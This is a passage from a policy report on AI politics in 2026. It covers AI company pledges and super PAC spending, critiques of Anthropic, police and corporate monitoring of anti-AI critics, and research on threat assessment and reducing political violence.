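The fund is a company that Anthropic owns entirely, so the public gets no vote and has no right to a payment. Anthropic says this arrangement lets it choose between different kinds of giving, and that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations. The fund also grows with the company, so it won't reassure people who think the company is growing too fast. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the pledge came as Anthropic prepared to sell shares and public reactions to AI grew more negative.

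Other proposals would give the public a right to the money. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* suggested an American Equity Fund that would give every adult shares and cash. Companies above a certain size would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay a similar tax in cash. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion a year, half the current value of Anthropic's whole fund. The *Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. A signed contract is harder to abandon than a pledge. Altman's plan would need a law, which any company that favours the plan could lobby for.

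Alaska shows that such a scheme can last. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and the dividend is so popular that cutting it is politically risky. That popularity is also the main danger of a similar scheme for AI. If voters received a yearly cheque that depended on AI companies' profits, they might oppose a safety law that reduced it, and a government that owned shares in those companies would lose money by blocking a dangerous model. Appointing independent managers and holding shares across the whole economy would weaken that conflict of interest. Public ownership addresses the complaint that a few people will get all the money, but not the fear that AI could escape human control.

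### What companies say and what they pay for

Altman has said that fear of AI is justified, and he signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million of their own money to Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, according to Federal Election Commission filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

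Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its side argues that differing state rules would slow American companies down and that America must not lose the AI race to China (Axios, *The AI influence network's power players*, 2026). Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Groups on that side warn of harm to jobs, children and the environment.

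AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in this election cycle. The table shows some of the races in Sataua's count, which draws largely on FEC filings.

| Contest | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Most or all of $4.8 million for Darline Graham, shared with a pro-data-centre super PAC | None listed | Graham lost |
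| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint lost |

Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the spending against her, calling her "Data Center Darline". The spending may not be why Graham lost, though, because Democrats did well across the country that night, and most of the Republicans either network supported lost.

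In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told Sledge the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future still ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

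Official filings show more about where this money went than where it came from. Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, said by the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First's three super PACs had raised only $9.2 million as of July, according to a tracker by Citation Needed. As a non-profit, the parent doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future has a similar non-profit and also routed over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

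Anthropic gave Public First Action millions of dollars on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for other expenses and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the network himself.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both sides. It counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leading figures, and argues that this money drowns out ordinary Americans. The November results suggest that voters still have influence, especially the 40 local measures that went against data centres. But Congress writes the details of AI law long after an election, when few voters are watching and organised interests tend to have more influence. A company that wants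 people to believe it supports regulation could stop funding election groups and publish every draft bill it sends to legislators.

### The case against Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first", and that the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

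*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges against Anthropic: it presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning everyone else about it; in February it dropped its promises to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short; and it has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include safety researchers, the heads of PauseAI and PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some, including Verdon, run AI or computing businesses. People who disagree this much about AI are unlikely to share a hidden motive, but they may have signed for incompatible reasons.

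Anthropic replies that it is running a "race to the top". It says it pushes its rivals to compete on safety by showing that a company can be careful and still succeed. Amodei had made the same case in October, replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, and added that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to China-based companies and backing California's SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger.

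One company's safety commitments can encourage its rivals to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities after Anthropic released its first one in 2023. But a company's example can also weaken its rivals' commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals didn't, it became easier for them to refuse to make such a promise. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, and a company that stops while its competitors carry on may achieve little. That is a reason for a law that stops all of them, and it also means that the public can't rely on any company's voluntary promise to stop.

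Critics who call safety talk marketing also have a point, because a sincere warning can still help sell shares. A company's actions when safety is expensive are better evidence of its motives. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei conceded that Anthropic had handled some matters on Calvin's list badly, including the letter to Congress and a draft bill that would have overridden much state law.

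Others think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend rules to their own benefit. The charge doesn't fit SB 53 well, because most of the law's duties apply only to the largest developers, Anthropic and its biggest rivals. It would fit a licence that every developer needed, since a large company can afford the lawyers. It also fits a weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws, because the largest companies would no longer have to follow state rules written for them.

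Anthropic and OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publicly supporting a bill that would let the government block their next model even if the companies thought it was safe. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, is one such bill. A company that objects to details of the bill could publish the amendments it wants, so everyone could see whether they would improve the bill or merely weaken it.

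## How can governments stop violence without treating critics as extremists?

Preventing shootings and firebombings is mostly a job for the police. They have to find a few dangerous people among the tens of millions of Americans who worry about AI, nearly all of whom break no law. Documents leaked in 2026 showed that American agencies had begun looking for "anti-technology extremists", and that some officers were treating lawful protest as a warning sign.

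### Where the label came from

WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* summarises them. According to Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*, one assessment came from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, which warned that protests against AI could lead to civil unrest or attacks on data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* points out that the bureau also seems to have grouped quite different ideologies together. One of its examples was the Zizians, the cult-like group described earlier.

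The FBI and DHS already have a definition that could help distinguish attackers from critics. In a 2021 report to Congress, they defined a domestic violent extremist as someone in the United States who pursues political or social goals through unlawful force or violence, without direction from a foreign terrorist group. They added that activism and strong rhetoric may not be extremism and may be constitutionally protected. The agencies sorted threats into categories such as racial violence, anti-government violence and violence over animal rights or the environment. None was about technology, so an attack on a data centre would probably have counted under "all other" threats.

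The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department, wrote a bulletin about data centres in December 2025. Sledge and Biddle (2026) published it six months later in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. The bulletin described domestic violent extremists as "likely interested in targeting" data centres and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects free speech and peaceful protest.

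The evidence was thin. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the centre relied on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports based on public information. It quoted internet users who wanted to "burn down" data centres or talked about visiting them with explosives. It also cited a Facebook meme and references to the war against machines in the *Dune* novels. The centre had "medium confidence" in its assessment and admitted it had no specific information about a plan to attack any site near Philadelphia.

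The bulletin was right that some violence was coming, since the shooting at Ron Gibson's home happened four months later. But the bulletin focused on buildings and protests, while most of the threats and attacks since then have targeted people, often local officials. None of the eight incidents described earlier happened in Pennsylvania.

The *Dune* references show how hard it is to judge a post. The day before the bulletin's apparent date, Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, wrote that it was "time to actually act", under a username taken from the same novels. So an officer had some reason to notice such references. But many people who dislike AI make them as a joke, and an officer can't tell from the joke alone which of those people is dangerous.

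Some politicians have instead described critics as tools of China. In June Republican lawmakers asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese influence campaign. But Republicans head 55% of that opposition, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026). In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution.

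The warning named no particular protest. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, infers that it was aimed at critics of AI, because two days earlier President Trump had begun posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy that led back to China. The inference is plausible but unproven. American law on foreign agents covers people who act at a foreign government's direction or request, not people who merely agree with it. A farmer who opposes a data centre for her own reasons therefore has nothing to report, but she may not know that, and such a vague warning could keep her away from the next protest.

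### The case for watching critics, and its costs

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a Philadelphia police spokesman, told the Inquirer that officers routinely analyse public information to spot threats and do not treat protected speech as a crime. Potential targets can argue more strongly for this monitoring because attackers often give warning signs. In a podcast interview months before the firebombing, Moreno-Gama suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives. If an officer had heard it and visited him, the attack might not have happened.

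That remark is much easier to pick out now than it would have been at the time. By the earlier calculation, even a test far better than any that exists would flag about 130,000 harmless people for each attacker. Broad monitoring also has a poor record. In 2012 a US Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of fusion centre reports to DHS and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The same year, a senior New York police officer testified that a unit set up to map the city's Muslim neighbourhoods had produced no terrorism leads in about six years. That unit was part of the predecessor to the bureau that has now written about anti-technology extremists.

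Monitoring can also make critics more hostile. A woman who learns that police have been reading her posts because she opposes a data centre has a new reason to think the authorities side with the developer. Watching lawful critics could deepen the feeling of being ignored, which surveys link to approval of violence, though nobody has tested this on critics of AI. Mauro Lubrano, whose history of anti-technology extremism was cited earlier, warns governments against securitisation, or treating a political dispute mainly as a security threat. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, thinks that has already happened there, and told the Inquirer that the bulletin would "demonize community opposition".

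In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on activists, including opponents of fracking.

### What does Anthropic monitor?

In September the news site Cybernews ran the headline *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The fullest reporting on the subject is an investigation for The American Prospect by Daniel Boguslaw, who relied on job advertisements, a podcast and earlier press reports. Anthropic did not reply to his request for comment, but its own documents contain quite a lot of information on the subject.

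Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists "activism" among the global threats the new employee will track, alongside terrorism, crime and hostile governments. The new employee will study wider risks to the company, while a protective intelligence team assesses individuals and groups who may be a danger to staff. Anthropic also advertised for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst* to assess "persons of concern" using established methods and build relationships with the police. In its advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Specialist*, the company says its security team protects its "people, assets, operations, and reputation".

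Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said on the podcast that a contractor called Samdesk gave his team an hour's notice that a protest would start earlier than planned, which let them take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several people who were later involved in incidents the company reported to police.

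This is a corporate security department that watches for protests and keeps records on people it considers dangerous. Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime", which makes it sound stranger than it is, since the purpose of any threat assessment is to act before a crime. No published evidence shows Anthropic infiltrating campaign groups or keeping files on people merely because they criticise it. But an outsider can't rule that out, and two phrases in the advertisements make the company harder to trust. Activism is not a threat in the way terrorism is, and a security team that protects a company's reputation has a reason to watch harmless critics. Anthropic could remove both phrases and publish a rule against keeping files on lawful campaigners.

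Anthropic can also see what people type into its chatbot, Claude. Few other targets of protest can read their critics' private writing. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, its chief executive, "in his sights", but would not give them the messages. Police did not arrest the man, who told a reporter he had been joking.

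In another case, Anthropic did give the FBI a user's messages after he threatened its headquarters. Police in South Korea visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). The company has made at least nine police reports this year, five over threats in chats, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). In those five, Anthropic gave police the users' identifying details, even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

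Saying nothing to the police can be far worse. OpenAI banned an account for misuse after some staff discussed whether to tell the police, but its leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. Eight months later, in February 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Mother Jones (2026). The attack had nothing to do with opposition to AI, and reporting the account might not have prevented it, because local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. But after such a case, any company will be inclined to report more. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy with Anthropic, because it could be liable if it stayed silent and someone was hurt. He also expects AI companies to report more innocent people as the companies become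 more hated.

A company shouldn't make the final judgment about how serious a threat is when it is the possible victim and only it can see the evidence. It could apply the same written threshold to threats against its staff as to threats against strangers, give police the relevant messages so they can judge for themselves, and publish how many users it reports each year and how many of those users the police charge.

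*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports on a campaign to have the federal government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The designation would let AI companies and federal agencies share more information about American citizens, and Boguslaw's unnamed sources think its main effect would be more surveillance of critics. He presents this as an industry campaign, but one of its leading supporters is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also published the September letter calling for binding safety standards. Protecting AI systems from hackers is a good reason to share information. The government could write the designation to cover break-ins and specific threats of violence and to exclude lawful protest.

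### What is known to reduce violence?

Threat assessment starts with what a person is doing, not what he believes. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked a prominent American, or come close to it, between 1949 and 1996. They found no common profile. Fewer than one in ten had sent a threat to the target or the police, but many had told somebody else what they were thinking, followed the target or obtained a weapon. A report from a worried friend could have been much more useful for finding people like these than their beliefs about AI.

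Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police work with mental health staff, deals with people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. In an early study of 100 of its cases, 86 people had a psychotic illness, and most of them later received treatment. In a later study of 100 cases, worrying behaviour and police contacts fell in the year after the centre stepped in. That study had no comparison group, and people tend to come to the centre's attention at their worst, so some would have improved anyway. The approach still seems relevant to AI, given that Moreno-Gama's lawyer says he was acutely psychotic during the attack.

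The best experiment on threat assessment comes from schools. Dewey Cornell and colleagues randomly assigned 40 Virginia schools to start using it immediately or after a year, and followed 201 students who had made threats. In the schools that used it, the odds that a student received counselling were about four times as high, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. This shows that schools can take threats seriously without relying on long suspensions. The trial was too small to show whether fewer students became violent, because serious attacks are rare.

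Research on repression mostly concerns armed conflicts. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Only one, a large military operation in 1972, was followed by a clear fall in the risk of attacks, and several were followed by a rise. Dugan and Erica Chenoweth found that repressive acts in Israel between 1987 and 2004 were generally followed by no change in terrorism or by more of it, while conciliatory acts tended to be followed by less. Governments may crack down when they expect trouble, which would make repression look worse than it is. These findings also may not apply to measures such as reading people's posts, which is far less severe than interning them without trial.

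Governments can punish particular crimes without repressing a movement. Intimidation of British animal researchers declined after courts jailed the leaders of the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, and peaceful opponents of animal testing kept campaigning.

Correcting false beliefs about opponents may also help. Joseph Mernyk and three colleagues ran four studies with 4,741 Americans before and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Democrats and Republicans both thought the other side's support for violence, or willingness to use it, was about 3.5 to 5.4 times its real level. Telling participants the true figures reduced their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. Some of the effect remained about a month later.

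Those percentages are large partly because few people supported violence in the first place. The studies also measured what people said, not what they did. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on AI companies' staff and their critics. But if each side overestimates how violent the other is, officials who describe a broad movement as extremist could make the problem worse. When officials report an attack, they could say how few people have been involved and that the main campaign groups condemned it.

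### Protecting officials without closing the door

Local officials need protection most urgently, because they face threats without a company's security budget. In a survey by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, 18% of local officeholders said they had experienced threats or attacks in the previous 18 months. A county could pay for basic security at officials' homes, take their home addresses off public websites, and give them a police contact who records every threat and looks for repeat offenders. If this cost $2,000 for each of Saline Township's five board members, the total would be under $5 per resident.

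Hiding addresses also withholds information that residents may need, such as whether a councillor lives in the district or owns land beside a proposed data centre. A clerk could keep the address private, confirm that the councillor lives in the district and publish any financial interest in the project.

Prosecutors should charge people for threats and violence, not for opinions, and American law largely requires this already. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish a call for violence only if the speaker intends to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors can convict someone of making a threat only if they show that the speaker at least knowingly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat.

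In 1966 an 18-year-old told a rally in Washington that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court later threw out his conviction because he was exaggerating to make a political point. A Claude user who uses the same phrase and claims to have bought a rifle gives police a good reason to check on him, but they can do that without charging him. This approach leaves a lot of frightening speech unpunished, including the wish that Saline Township's board members would die of Lyme disease. Officials who receive messages like that need support even when nobody has committed a crime.

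Police files need a similar limit. Federal rules for intelligence databases shared between police forces require reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in a crime, and bar records of political views unless they directly relate to a crime. A general bulletin that quotes anonymous critics can fall outside those rules because it doesn't involve opening a file on anyone. Fusion centres could apply the same test before circulating a bulletin, and leave out lawful protest unless they have evidence of a planned crime. They would miss some early hints, but so far there is little evidence that such hints lead police to attackers.

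Towns should also keep their meetings open after a threat. Cancelling a hearing lets one anonymous caller take away everyone else's chance to speak. Posting a police officer at the door and letting people speak by video costs some money and may put a few people off, but it is better than having no hearing. If a speaker runs over time, the chair can cut off the microphone. Police in Oklahoma instead arrested a farmer who had spoken for a few seconds too long, which protected nobody and gave his neighbours another reason to feel that officials didn't want to hear them.

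Police could get more useful information from campaign groups than from searching social media, because members know one another. A campaigner warned AI companies about Sam Kirchner, the missing co-founder of Stop AI, and a mother called the police about the alleged White House plot. But people have to trust the police before they will call. For a study published in 2010, Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in New York. Those who thought the police treated people fairly and consulted the community about how they worked were more willing to report a possible terrorist threat. The study shows a correlation, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they had done.

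A police force could name one officer whom groups like PauseAI can call for advice when a member frightens them, with a mental health worker available for cases that involve no crime. The force would have to promise not to use that officer to recruit informants or collect membership lists. Police would lose some intelligence, and a few activists would still suspect a trap. But a group that has been expelling its most worrying members and then losing track of them could call the officer first.
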